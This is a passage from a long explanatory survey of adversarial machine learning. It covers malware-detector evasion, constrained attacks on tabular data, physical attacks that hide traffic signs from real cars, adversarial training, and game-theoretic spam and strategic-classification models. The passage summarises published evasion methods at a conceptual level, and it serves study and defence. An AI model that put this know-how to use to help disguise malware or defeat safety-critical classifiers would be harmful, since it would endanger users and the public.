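A defender can also flag a program if either an ordinary or a monotone detector finds it suspicious. Incer and colleagues' combined detector caught 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector caught 56%, and the attacker couldn't disguise any of that malware with the changes Incer and colleagues considered easy. The other 17%, which only the ordinary detector caught, could still evade detection.

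Microsoft has used monotone models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018. It reports that one of them blocked malware that all the other models missed, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. The monotone models ignore digital signatures, which helps against attackers who obtain trusted signatures by impersonating registered businesses.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) treats a PDF file as a tree of objects and proposes a narrower guarantee that applies only to malicious files. The detector must still flag such a file no matter how much an attacker inserts into it. Unlike under full monotonicity, insertions into harmless files may lower the score.

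These guarantees against additions do not stop an attacker from removing or hiding malicious features. Herzog and colleagues note that attackers can do both, but did not test such attacks. To evade a monotone detector, an attacker must therefore remove or hide enough of those features while keeping the malware working, and none of these studies measured how hard this is.

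## Which feature changes cannot be made at all?

A deceiver cannot make some versions of an object at all. The phishing study represented this by giving certain changes an infinite cost, which works for a single feature such as a domain's age. It doesn't work when an attacker can make either of two changes but not both. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a malicious PDF file. Adding a harmless object makes the file larger, so an attacker who only adds an object can't also reduce the file's size. But a program that edits the feature vector directly can make both changes in one step, and may then report an evasion that an attacker couldn't carry out with a real file.

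### From a feature vector back to an object

A detector computes an object's features by a fixed procedure, φ, so an object z has the feature vector x = φ(z). An attacker who has found a vector that the detector accepts must then find an object that has it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. The problem may have many answers, because different objects can share a vector. For example, if a detector recorded only the permissions that an app requests, a torch app and a piece of spyware that request the same ones would have the same vector. The problem may also have no answer, as with the PDF file.

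The problem affects programs but largely not image files, where an attacker can change each pixel independently. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, so no gradient leads from the detector's score back to the code. The attacker has to alter the program, recompute its features and check the result.

The alteration often changes more features than the attacker wanted. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes *side-effect features*, η. If the attacker wants to add δ to the vector and makes a series of alterations T to the object, the result is

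φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Code added to a program may need other components to run, and the detector may record those too. Suppose a linear detector flags programs that score above 0, and a program scores 3. The attacker finds a change that should lower the score by 4, to −1. If the change also adds two features with a weight of +1 each, the score is +1 and the detector still flags the program. Such side effects can also help the attacker, but they are hard to predict because the same addition can have different side effects in two programs.

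Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attacker can evade a detector with a real object only if some permitted change to the feature vector evades it. If a complete search of the vectors finds no such change, no real object will work either. They also proved that such a change is enough if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, without side effects. Attackers can do this with image files but seldom with programs.

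The success rate of a complete search over feature vectors is therefore an upper limit on real attackers' success rate, provided the search covers every change they could make. A search limited to small changes, as in most tests on images, gives no such limit.

### Four conditions for a real disguise

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that the designer of an attack on real objects should specify, including which alterations are available. For instance, an attacker who has only the finished program may be able to add code but not safely remove any.

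An attacker also cannot make changes that stop the object from doing what it must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run the original and altered programs on a set of tests and compare the results. A claim that an altered program still works therefore means only that it passed those tests.

The object may also have to look plausible to a person who inspects it, and judging this usually requires people. Plausibility matters less for a program's code, which few victims read before running it, than for a phishing page, because few people will enter a password on a page that looks wrong.

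Finally, the changes have to survive any processing before classification. Compressing an image can erase a fine pattern of pixels, and an analysis tool can strip out code that never runs.

When Pierazzi and colleagues applied these conditions to earlier attacks on malware detectors, they found weaknesses in all of them. One attack added declarations that a check for unused permissions would remove. Another left traces that simple software could find without machine learning, and a third may have changed programs so much that many stopped working. Only about 40 of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial learning from the previous six years dealt with malware, and many of those altered feature vectors without building a program.

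### Columns that depend on one another

Constraints on tabular data are easier to write down. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, mention network records with columns for total bytes, number of connections and bytes per connection. In every real record, the total bytes equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection.

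Suppose a record has 12 connections of 500 bytes each, for a total of 6,000 bytes. An attack that treats the columns as independent might change the number of connections to 12.4 and the bytes per connection to 480, but leave the total at 6,000. Traffic can't have 12.4 connections, and 12.4 × 480 is 5,952, not 6,000. A detector given only these three numbers might accept the record, but no attacker could send traffic that produces it.

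Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write such rules in a general form:

gⱼ(x) ≤ uⱼ for every rule j.

Each gⱼ is a function of the features, and uⱼ is its upper limit. The rule a = b × c becomes two such constraints, a − bc ≤ 0 and bc − a ≤ 0. Constraints of this form can also require that a loan isn't negative or that a debt-to-income ratio equals debt divided by income.

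An attack can respect the rules in several ways. The gradient-based part of CAA, the attack on tabular data mentioned earlier, subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule:

L(θ, x, y) − Σⱼ penalty(x, rule j).

After each step, it also repairs the record, for example by recalculating a from b and c. FENCE, an attack on detectors of traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), starts with the feature with the largest gradient and then updates every feature that depends on it.

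Dyrmishi and colleagues checked altered botnet records against a list of known rules. None of the records made by ordinary projected gradient descent satisfied the rules, while all of those made by FENCE did. A record that breaks a rule is impossible, but one that satisfies them all may still be impossible, because the list may be incomplete.

Nishad and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and breaks no rule. By that standard, projected gradient descent would have had a success rate of zero on the botnet data, no matter how often it fooled the detector. Their own method looks for a single change that an attacker could apply to every record of a class. On data about loans, network traffic, medicine and industrial systems, it succeeded between 2.9 and 47.9 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier method. It can also learn the rules from data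 if nobody has written them down.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) is more lenient. Its testing tool, AURORA, offers five attacks, each with and without constraints. The constrained versions round numbers where necessary and keep exactly one value for each categorical feature. When AURORA calculates a model's robustness, it gives less weight to altered records that are far from the original. A record within a set distance counts fully, and one at twice that distance counts a tenth as much.

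AURORA's treatment of impossible records is questionable. It penalizes an invalid record only if the record is already beyond the set distance, so a nearby record with two email providers in a one-provider column would still count fully. Its validity checks also cover only categorical features, so they would miss byte counts that don't add up. A record that breaks a rule is impossible at any distance, so the stricter scoring that Nishad and colleagues use seems better.

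Rules between columns don't make a classifier safe, though. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* used CAA to attack two foundation models on a credit dataset with 28 features and nine nonlinear rules. These models learn from large amounts of synthetic data and can then classify a new table from a set of labelled examples. They correctly classified 8.5% and 10.2% of the attacked records from the class under attack. The most robust specialised model reached 52.6%, and 81.5% after adversarial training. The attacker had to obey all nine rules in every case, so the differences come from the models.

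### Software that has to keep working

An attacker who alters malware has to preserve its harmful function, which restricts the options much more than a rule about byte counts does. But Pierazzi and colleagues built thousands of Android apps, using only additions, that evaded both an established detector and a hardened version that spreads its weights evenly so that attackers have to change more features. Each app took a few minutes on average.

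The range of available alterations can matter more than how cleverly an attacker chooses among them. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested several attack methods that used the same set of alterations to Android malware and could submit up to 20 versions of each sample to the target detector. The target returned only a verdict, but the attacker could also try alterations on a substitute detector. Across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, the best method evaded detection for 78.8% of samples, while choosing alterations at random did so for 59.4%.

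Rullo (2026) argues in *Phantomware* that some malware may have no variant that evades a given detector. Every variant that keeps the malware's function still does the harm, so the detector may flag all of them, in which case no attack can succeed. Rullo adds that even if evading variants exist, no fixed number of attempts guarantees that an attacker will find one.

The reasoning is correct but proves little. E(m, D) is empty for a detector that flags everything, and the reasoning doesn't identify a useful detector for which it is also empty. The monotone detectors in the previous section are a better example. If the attacker can only make additions that lower no feature, no program these detectors flag has an evading version. It is much harder to show that no evading version exists when the attacker can rewrite the program freely, because nobody can list all the programs that do the same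 thing.

Rullo also ran 11 automated attacks on five malware samples from each of 57 families, looking for altered versions that evaded detection. The least successful attack failed on 99% of the samples and the most successful on 3.5%, so one attack's failure is weak evidence that a sample has no evading version. Only 1.7% of the samples, about five of the 285, resisted all 11 attacks. The true share with no evading version could be lower, because the attacks stopped after at most 80 rounds and other methods might have succeeded, or higher, because Rullo did not check that the altered programs still worked.

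### Objects seen by a camera

Someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign can't directly set the pixels that a car's classifier receives. The attacker chooses what to print, but the pixels also depend on the distance, angle, light and camera, so a pattern that fools the classifier in one photograph may fail in another taken a metre further along the road.

The usual remedy is to design the pattern for many viewing conditions at once, a method called *expectation over transformation*. Let t be a random viewing condition that turns the altered sign into an image. The attacker then solves

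maximise the average over t of L(θ, t(x + δ), y) over printable patterns δ.

The program estimates the average by simulating the sign at various distances, angles and light levels, then follows the gradient of the combined loss. Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's confidence by 0.6 at 10 metres but has no effect at 20 or 30, while another lowers it by 0.3 at all three distances. The averages are 0.2 and 0.3, so the method selects the second.

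This covers only the conditions the attacker thought to simulate. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) left open whether a pattern can work under all conditions if the attacker hasn't modelled each of them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later reported that speed-limit signs designed with random variations consistently fooled a commercial system under real driving conditions, though this result is for only one system.

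Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They first reproduced three published attacks on research models. The success rates were 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, close to or above the original figures, so the reproduced attacks worked. They then tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models, all from the 15 bestselling brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software and designed the patterns on substitute models.

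The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the attacks that always worked had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original transfer tests, so those tests were a poor guide to individual cars, sometimes overestimating an attack's success and sometimes underestimating it.

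Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation is memory. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the car at every moment when it could detect the sign. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, fooling it once is enough. If an attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances of success are

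- hiding a sign: pⁿ
- faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 such moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall only 12% of the time, while a faking attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall 88% of the time. Successive camera images resemble each other, so the real difference is probably smaller. But when Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier attacks to allow for memory, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

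A high average success rate across viewing conditions is therefore a poor goal for someone who wants to hide a sign. A pattern that works from nine positions out of ten has an excellent average, but the car will still detect the sign as it drives past. The test on real cars covered only hiding, so its low success rate doesn't show that fake signs would rarely work, and the car's memory makes it easier to fool with a fake sign.

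### Does training on impossible inputs help?

In the malware experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, making one realistic altered file took 45 seconds, while projected gradient descent altered a feature vector in 0.002 seconds. A defender would therefore much prefer to train on altered vectors, even if no real object matches them.

Adversarial training that permits impossible feature vectors should in principle work if the permitted vectors also include all the real disguises, as in the cost-aware training with email addresses that were part Gmail and part Yahoo. It fails if they leave out some real disguises, or if the training search keeps finding the same few points and never reaches the rest. Resisting impossible inputs may also make the classifier less accurate on real ones.

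Tong and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost use the structure of a file, and PDFRate uses its content and descriptive data. Tong and colleagues retrained the detectors on real altered files or on altered feature vectors. They then attacked each detector with a program that builds real files and runs them in isolation to check that they are still harmful. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files that the attack failed to disguise:

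| Detector | Original | Trained on real altered files | Trained on altered vectors | Trained on altered vectors with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |

The last column depends on *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. SL2013 has eight of them among 6,087 features. Preventing the training program from changing those eight raised resistance from 62% to 87% and caused fewer false alarms than training on unrestricted vectors. Statistical methods are bad at finding conserved features, because a feature can be typical of malware only because malware writers are lazy. For instance, many malicious PDFs name no author, but adding a name is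 easy.

Training on real files looks best for SL2013, but there the detector faced the same attack that it had trained on. Tong and colleagues then tried a different attack, which adds features typical of harmless files. It evaded most of the detectors trained on real files every time, and never evaded those trained on vectors with conserved features fixed. (These altered files existed only as vectors, but Tong and colleagues argue that the additions would be easy to make.)

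Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the protection gained by training a detector on impossible examples varied between three kinds of data. For botnet traffic, this training gave full protection. On one dataset, the FENCE attack evaded the original detector every time, but the retrained detector caught every attack. For malware, the training helped little or not at all.

Results for text fell in between. An unrealistic attack misspells words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while a realistic one replaces them with synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". Dyrmishi and colleagues trained classifiers on each kind of example, then attacked them with a different synonym method. On film reviews, accuracy under attack was 12.2% without adversarial training, 19.6% after training on misspellings and 27.5% after training on synonyms. Training on up to four times as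 many misspellings did not close the gap.

The paper explains the differences partly by the direction in which the attacks moved records. In the botnet data, the possible and impossible attacks moved them in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. In the malware data, the directions differed and the impossible changes were much smaller. But direction can't be the whole explanation, since the text attacks had similarities of 0.89 and 0.92 and the protection was only partial. How much of the classifier's internal representation the attacks cover seems to matter more. The misspelled reviews lay close together in that representation, while the reviews with synonyms were spread over regions that the misspelled ones didn't reach.

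Newer results also suggest that coverage matters more than realism. McFadden and colleagues trained Android malware detectors against two attacks, both of which make only realistic alterations. One is greedy and always tries the alteration that looks best, so it keeps returning to the same few. The other, REPLICANT, learns by trial and error and explores many combinations. These are the average success rates of each attack afterwards, with full access to the detector:

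| Detector trained against | Greedy attack succeeds | REPLICANT succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Training against REPLICANT gave better protection even from the greedy attack. Both sets of training examples were realistic, so realism can't explain the difference.

Rullo used training examples that do not correspond to any real program. The detector reduces each program to 128 numbers before classifying it. Rullo took the numbers for harmless programs, shifted them towards those of a malware family, and trained the last stage of the detector to flag the results. The method was meant for new malware families with only a handful of known samples, and it raised detection of later samples from 89% to 98%. Training on the output of all 11 attacks did about as well for most families, but making those examples took 655 minutes per family, compared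 with about six for Rullo's method.

The retrained detectors also caught 96% of 1,961 samples that had evaded the original. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the attacks had targeted the original detector, and an attacker would now target the retrained ones. False alarms rose from under 1% of harmless programs to between 1% and 8%, which could make a detector unusable on a computer with thousands of harmless programs.

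A defender can therefore train on impossible inputs, as long as those inputs cover what real attackers could do and the false alarms stay tolerable. Keeping the features that attackers can't change fixed during training is an easy way to improve it, but only if the defender identifies those features correctly.

### When the attacker gets new tools

No attacker can break the rule that total bytes equal connections times bytes per connection. Most other limits depend on the tools attackers currently have, so a defence that relies on those limits can fail suddenly when the tools improve.

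McFadden and colleagues measured this by withholding half of the available alterations. They trained detectors against REPLICANT with the remaining half, and an attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then returned the withheld alterations to the attacker in stages, and with the full set it succeeded 91.3% of the time. The same attacker succeeded 9.9% of the time against detectors that had trained against the full set, so the first group of detectors failed because they had never trained against the withheld alterations, not because those alterations were especially hard to resist.

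Conserved features can fail in the same way. Tong and colleagues built a detector that used only the four conserved features of the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. It missed every file in a custom attack that exploited a flaw in how the detector's software read PDFs. The malicious parts were still in the files, but the software no longer recorded them, so the attacker had changed the features without changing what the files did. The full detector, trained on vectors with the same four features fixed, still caught 98% of the files because it could also use the other 131 features.

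Language models may make such surprises more common by making programs easier to rewrite. A defender who marks a change as impossible should therefore record the reason, because a change that no known tool can make today may be possible next year, while one that breaks an arithmetic rule will still be impossible.

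## What changes when classifier and attacker respond to each other?

Most of the experiments described so far attacked a fixed classifier, so they show how vulnerable it was when it was tested. But a defender who notices the attacks will retrain the classifier, and the attackers will then change their disguises. Attackers may also give up if a disguise costs more than the fraud earns, even though it would still count as a success in an experiment that measures evasions. A defender may tolerate some fraud if stopping it would mean blocking too many honest customers. Game theory can represent these decisions.

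### One round between a spammer and a filter

In the spam experiments that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, the spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and pays for every change to it. The filter's owner gains 1 for each correct verdict, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message that the filter blocks. (The game also allows for the cost of measuring features, which is negligible for email but can be high in counter-terrorism.)

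The game starts with a naive Bayes filter. It scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks messages above a threshold. The spammer knows the filter and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Finding that set exactly is NP-hard, but rounding the scores lets a program find an approximate answer quickly, and finer rounding makes the answer more precise. If the lowest-cost set costs more than 20, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

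The filter's owner then responds. Knowing how the spammer chooses disguises, the owner can work out which spam messages would end up as a given message x′, and add up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every spam message x that the spammer would send as x′.

Legitimate senders don't change their messages in this game, so the probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same.

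In this invented example, the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10. Blocking s spam messages and l legitimate ones earns s − 10l, while accepting them earns l − s, so blocking is better if s is more than 5.5 times l. The spammer can add the word "linguistics" at a cost of 1.

| Message contains | Legitimate messages | Spam before disguise | Old filter | Spam after disguise | New filter |
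|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 10 | 100 | Blocks | 0 | Accepts |
| "free" and "linguistics" | 2 | 1 | Accepts | 101 | Blocks |

The new filter blocks the disguised spam, all of which the old one would accept. It also blocks only 2 legitimate messages instead of 10, because spammers no longer send the undisguised version. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where the spammer's changes helped the filter avoid false alarms.

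They tested the game on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With a penalty of 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any disguise. These are the numbers it missed afterwards:

| What the spammer could do | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
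| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Against added words, adapting the filter cancelled the whole benefit of the disguise. But the spammer in this test believed that the ordinary filter was still in use. Dalvi and colleagues calculated one round of responses, not an equilibrium. In the invented example, the spammer's obvious next move is to stop adding "linguistics", and the new filter will then accept all 100 messages. The owner would have to return to the old filter, and the cycle would start again.

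Something similar happened when Dalvi and colleagues simulated more rounds. The spammer added innocent-looking words, the retrained filter treated them as suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and they came to look innocent again. The filter's payoff alternated between two values and never settled. (Choosing between filters at random can break such a cycle, as swapping at random did in the honeypot game.)

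An equilibrium is hard to calculate because there are so many strategies. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 messages, and a filter can accept or block each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists if changing one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires the probability of every possible message, which neither side knows.

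### When there is a single equilibrium

The problem becomes more manageable if both sides choose from a continuous range. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, study a game in which a filter's owner chooses the weights of a linear classifier while senders choose how far to shift their messages. Neither side sees the other's choice, and each minimises its own cost:

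- owner: loss from wrong verdicts on the shifted messages + ρ₁ × size of the weights
- senders: loss from the verdicts on their messages + ρ₂ × distance between the shifted messages and the originals

The game doesn't have to be zero-sum. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen accounts, not to maximize the email provider's mistakes.

At least one Nash equilibrium exists if the losses and penalties are smooth and convex, roughly meaning bowl-shaped, and each side chooses from a bounded convex set. Having several equilibria would be a problem. If each side played its part in a different one, both could do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues therefore worked out when there is only one. Their main conditions are that the two sides' losses have the same curvature and that ρ₁ × ρ₂ is above a certain bound. Roughly, each side's own costs must restrain it more than the other side's choices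 push it around. If senders can change their messages cheaply, ρ₂ is low, so the owner needs a high ρ₁, which keeps the weights small. (A 2009 version of this theorem had a flawed proof, which Kanzow discovered.)

Convexity is a restriction because a word is either in a message or not. A program can get around this by allowing words to be partly present, as cost-aware training did with email providers, but the resulting filter is more cautious than it needs to be.

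### When the spammer can see the filter

A Nash equilibrium is a poor guide if spammers can test the filter before they send their messages. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) therefore have the owner commit to a filter first, and the senders respond after seeing it. The owner then has to predict only the senders' best response to each filter, and it doesn't matter whether the simultaneous game has one equilibrium or several. Assuming that senders see the filter is cautious, since email providers don't publish their filters and spammers learn only part of how a filter works by probing it.

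In the simplest version, the senders' loss is the spam score itself, w · x, and shifting a message from x to x′ costs ρ₂/2 times the squared distance. The best response is

x′ = x − w/ρ₂,

which lowers the score by |w|²/ρ₂. With two weights of 3 and 4, and ρ₂ = 10, every score falls by 25/10 = 2.5. The owner therefore trains the filter so that spam still scores above the threshold after a fall of this size. Large weights make that harder, because doubling every weight doubles the difference between the scores of spam and legitimate mail but quadruples the fall.

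Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old emails at a time and tested them on later emails from four collections. This gave 80 comparisons between each pair of methods. Their best Stackelberg filter had these results:

| Compared with | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (an ordinary linear classifier) | 69 | 6 |
| Filter trained for senders who want to do maximum damage | 48 | 9 |
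| Filter based on a Nash equilibrium | 16 | 14 |

Planning for the worst case worked less well than planning for senders with their own aims. The order of moves made little difference. The game-based methods had almost no advantage on a collection covering only about three months, probably because spam had changed little in that time.

This is a better test than a simulation because the emails came from real spammers. But those spammers were responding to the filters in use at the time and never saw the ones in the experiment. The results are good evidence that a filter lasts longer if its owner plans for change, but they don't show much about which game-theoretic model fits spammers and filter owners.

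### Adversarial training as a game

Adversarial training is also a Stackelberg game, in which the developer commits to parameters θ and the attacker then chooses the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The game is zero-sum because changes within the limit cost the attacker nothing. Cost-aware training gives the attacker other options. Kireev and colleagues, for example, allowed the attacker not to attack when the profit would be too small.

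To solve this game, the developer has to consider how attackers will respond to the new parameters. Retraining a detector once on successful attacks falls short of this, because those attacks were responses to the old parameters. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, compared one round of retraining with several. They describe the defender's task as *bilevel optimisation*, which means one optimisation problem inside another:

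minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x + δ*(θ), y), where δ*(θ) is the attacker's best response to θ.

They approximated the solution by repetition. An attack tool called MAB-malware altered the malware in the training data until the current detector missed it. The program then retrained the detector on the original files and on the altered files from every round so far, and the tool attacked again. Finally, the tool attacked each detector with malware that had not been in the training data. The table shows how often it evaded detection:

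| Malware family | Ordinary detector | Retrained once | Retrained repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but hardly helped with DCRat. Repeated retraining worked for all three families without reducing accuracy on unaltered files. In successive rounds, the tool produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 new evasive versions of Strab, so it would have been easy to stop after the third round, when the detector looked much safer than it was. Training on the files from all earlier rounds probably helped prevent a cycle like the one in the spam game, where the simulated filter learned only from the latest round.

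Jurečková and colleagues describe the result as an approximate Nash equilibrium, which seems too strong. At an equilibrium, no available attack does better, but the same tool made the attacks for both training and testing. The Android experiments by McFadden and colleagues showed that a detector trained this way can still fail against alterations missing from its training. The percentages also suggest that there were only about 50 test files per family, and if none of 50 files evades a detector, the true evasion rate could still be around 6%.

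After repeated retraining, attackers also needed many more queries to evade the detector. Evading the ordinary Strab detector took an average of 31 queries, while evading the final one took 3,118, although the latter figure seems to come from a single file. An attacker who pays for queries or risks discovery with each one might give up long before that.

### When honest people respond too

In the malware game, only the attacker wants to change anything. But when a bank or university uses a classifier, nearly everyone it judges wants to be accepted, including the people who should be. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who find out can fill the attic with unread books. This doesn't make their children better students,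 so the school would like to judge families by the books they had before they found out.

Hardt and colleagues model this interaction as a Stackelberg game. The institution publishes a classifier, and each person then decides whether to change some features at a cost. The institution's payoff is its accuracy in judging people as they originally were.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a score of at least 60. Acceptance is worth $40 to each applicant, and each extra point costs $10 but doesn't make the applicant any likelier to repay. Anyone up to 4 points short will then pay to reach the pass mark. (Someone exactly 4 points short only breaks even, but assume that they go ahead.) With a pass mark of 60, the lender accepts everyone whose original score was at least 56. Raising the pass mark by 4 restores the old boundary:

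| Original score | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 57 | Pays $30 and is accepted | Rejected |
| 60 | Accepted | Pays $40 and is accepted |
| 62 | Accepted | Pays $20 and is accepted |
| 64 | Accepted | Accepted |

With the higher pass mark, the lender makes the same decisions it would make if nobody could change their score. The higher mark also deters unqualified applicants from trying to raise their scores. An applicant with an original score of 59, for example, would have to spend $50 to get an approval worth $40.

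However, qualified applicants with scores from 60 to 63 now have to pay an extra $10 to $40 to get a loan. If there is one applicant at each whole score, applicants spend $100 in total under either pass mark, but raising it from 60 to 64 shifts that expense from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that this conflict is general. Any classifier that gives the institution better results than one that ignores gaming also places a greater burden on qualified people. The institution could compromise with a pass mark of 62, which would let in unqualified applicants with scores of 58 and 59 but require no qualified applicant to pay more than $20.

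That paper measures the burden by how much a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, even if the person decides not to. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only what people actually spend. The two measures agree when the pass mark is 64. When it is 66, a qualified applicant with a score of 60 would need to spend $60 and would give up, so the burden is $60 by the first measure and zero by the second. The first measure seems fairer, because the applicant has lost the loan.

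### When a single threshold is enough

Hardt and colleagues showed that an institution can use the same approach with many features if the costs are *separable*:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same, so every set of features has a price, and changing from one set to another costs the difference. Suppose a school looks at books, which cost $5 each, and music certificates, which cost $20 each. Eight books cost $40, and so do four books and a certificate. According to the formula, a family with either set could switch to the other for free, so the school gains nothing by accepting one and rejecting the other. It only has to choose a minimum total price. A program can do this quickly by trying different minimums on labelled examples and counting the errors that remain after everyone has responded.

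The formula lets people offset the cost of new features by giving up old ones, which is questionable when they can't sell what they give up. The problem is much harder without some such structure. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, even getting close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, although the institution knows the correct classification for everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers local optima, which may not be the best classifiers overall.

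Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They gave 15 features rough costs based on how much revenue a spammer would lose. For example, removing a web link was ten times as expensive as adding a word, after adjusting for how much each feature varies. The simulated spammers' costs differed from those the method assumed, but it still did better than a support vector machine, even when the spammers made only small changes. This result is more encouraging than Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's proof that wrong costs can make a classifier no better than guessing, but the proof is about the worst case, and the experiment used only one dataset and simulated responses.

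### How costs affect what a classifier can learn

Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, combine evasion attacks and strategic classification in one model. Each person has a number r, which is the value of being accepted and is negative for someone who would rather be rejected. A person with features x changes them to whichever z gives the highest value of

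r × (1 if the classifier accepts z, otherwise 0) − c(z; x).

If r is 1 for everyone, this is the game Hardt and colleagues studied. If everyone wants to be misclassified, it is an evasion attack.

The number of labelled examples that a learner needs depends on the *strategic VC dimension*, d. This is the largest number of people for whom the available classifiers can produce every possible combination of verdicts, after the people have responded. A number of examples proportional to

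(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough to get within ε of the lowest achievable error rate with probability 1 − δ. Sundaram and colleagues proved that d depends heavily on the costs:

| Classifiers | Costs | Strategic VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Separable, and nobody is indifferent to the verdict | At most 2 |
| Linear, n features | A distance (norm) that is the same for everyone | n + 1 |
| Linear, two or more features | A distance that can differ arbitrarily between people | Can be infinite |

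Without gaming, the dimension d for linear classifiers on n features is also n + 1. So if everyone has the same costs, gaming doesn't increase the number of examples this guarantee requires.

If d is infinite, the guarantee no longer applies, however many examples the learner has. In the proof, each person has a different set of changes worth making, so for any group of people there is a linear classifier that exactly that group can satisfy with those changes. A learner could then match any set of labels in the training data without learning anything that applies to new people. This problem arises when the differences in cost between people follow no rule, and separable costs avoid it because they follow a simple rule even when they differ between people.

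Even with enough examples, a program may not be able to find a good classifier quickly. Sundaram and colleagues studied the standard approach, which looks for the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data after people respond. Suppose everyone faces the same costs and some linear classifier makes no errors. The search is then fast if everyone who should be rejected wants acceptance at least as much as anyone who should be accepted. That condition may hold for a fraud ring that values an account more than any ordinary customer does, but it fails if some honest borrowers need a loan more than the fraudsters do. Without any restriction on how much people want acceptance, the search is NP-hard.

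### What each side has to know

Researchers can use these games to predict how attackers will adapt, which attacks are not worth making, and how large the burden on honest people will be. Tests on a fixed classifier measure none of these. The predictions require knowing the costs and payoffs of everyone involved. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer and the filter's owner each know all of the other's costs and payoffs. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and defenders often know even less about attackers.

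The lender's pass mark of 64 shows how much depends on these numbers. It is right only if acceptance is worth four times as much as a point costs:

| True value of acceptance | True cost of a point | Points that people will add | Lowest original score accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $10 | Up to 4 | 60 |
| $80 | $10 | Up to 8 | 56 |
| $40 | $5 | Up to 8 | 56 |
| $20 | $10 | Up to 2 | 62 |

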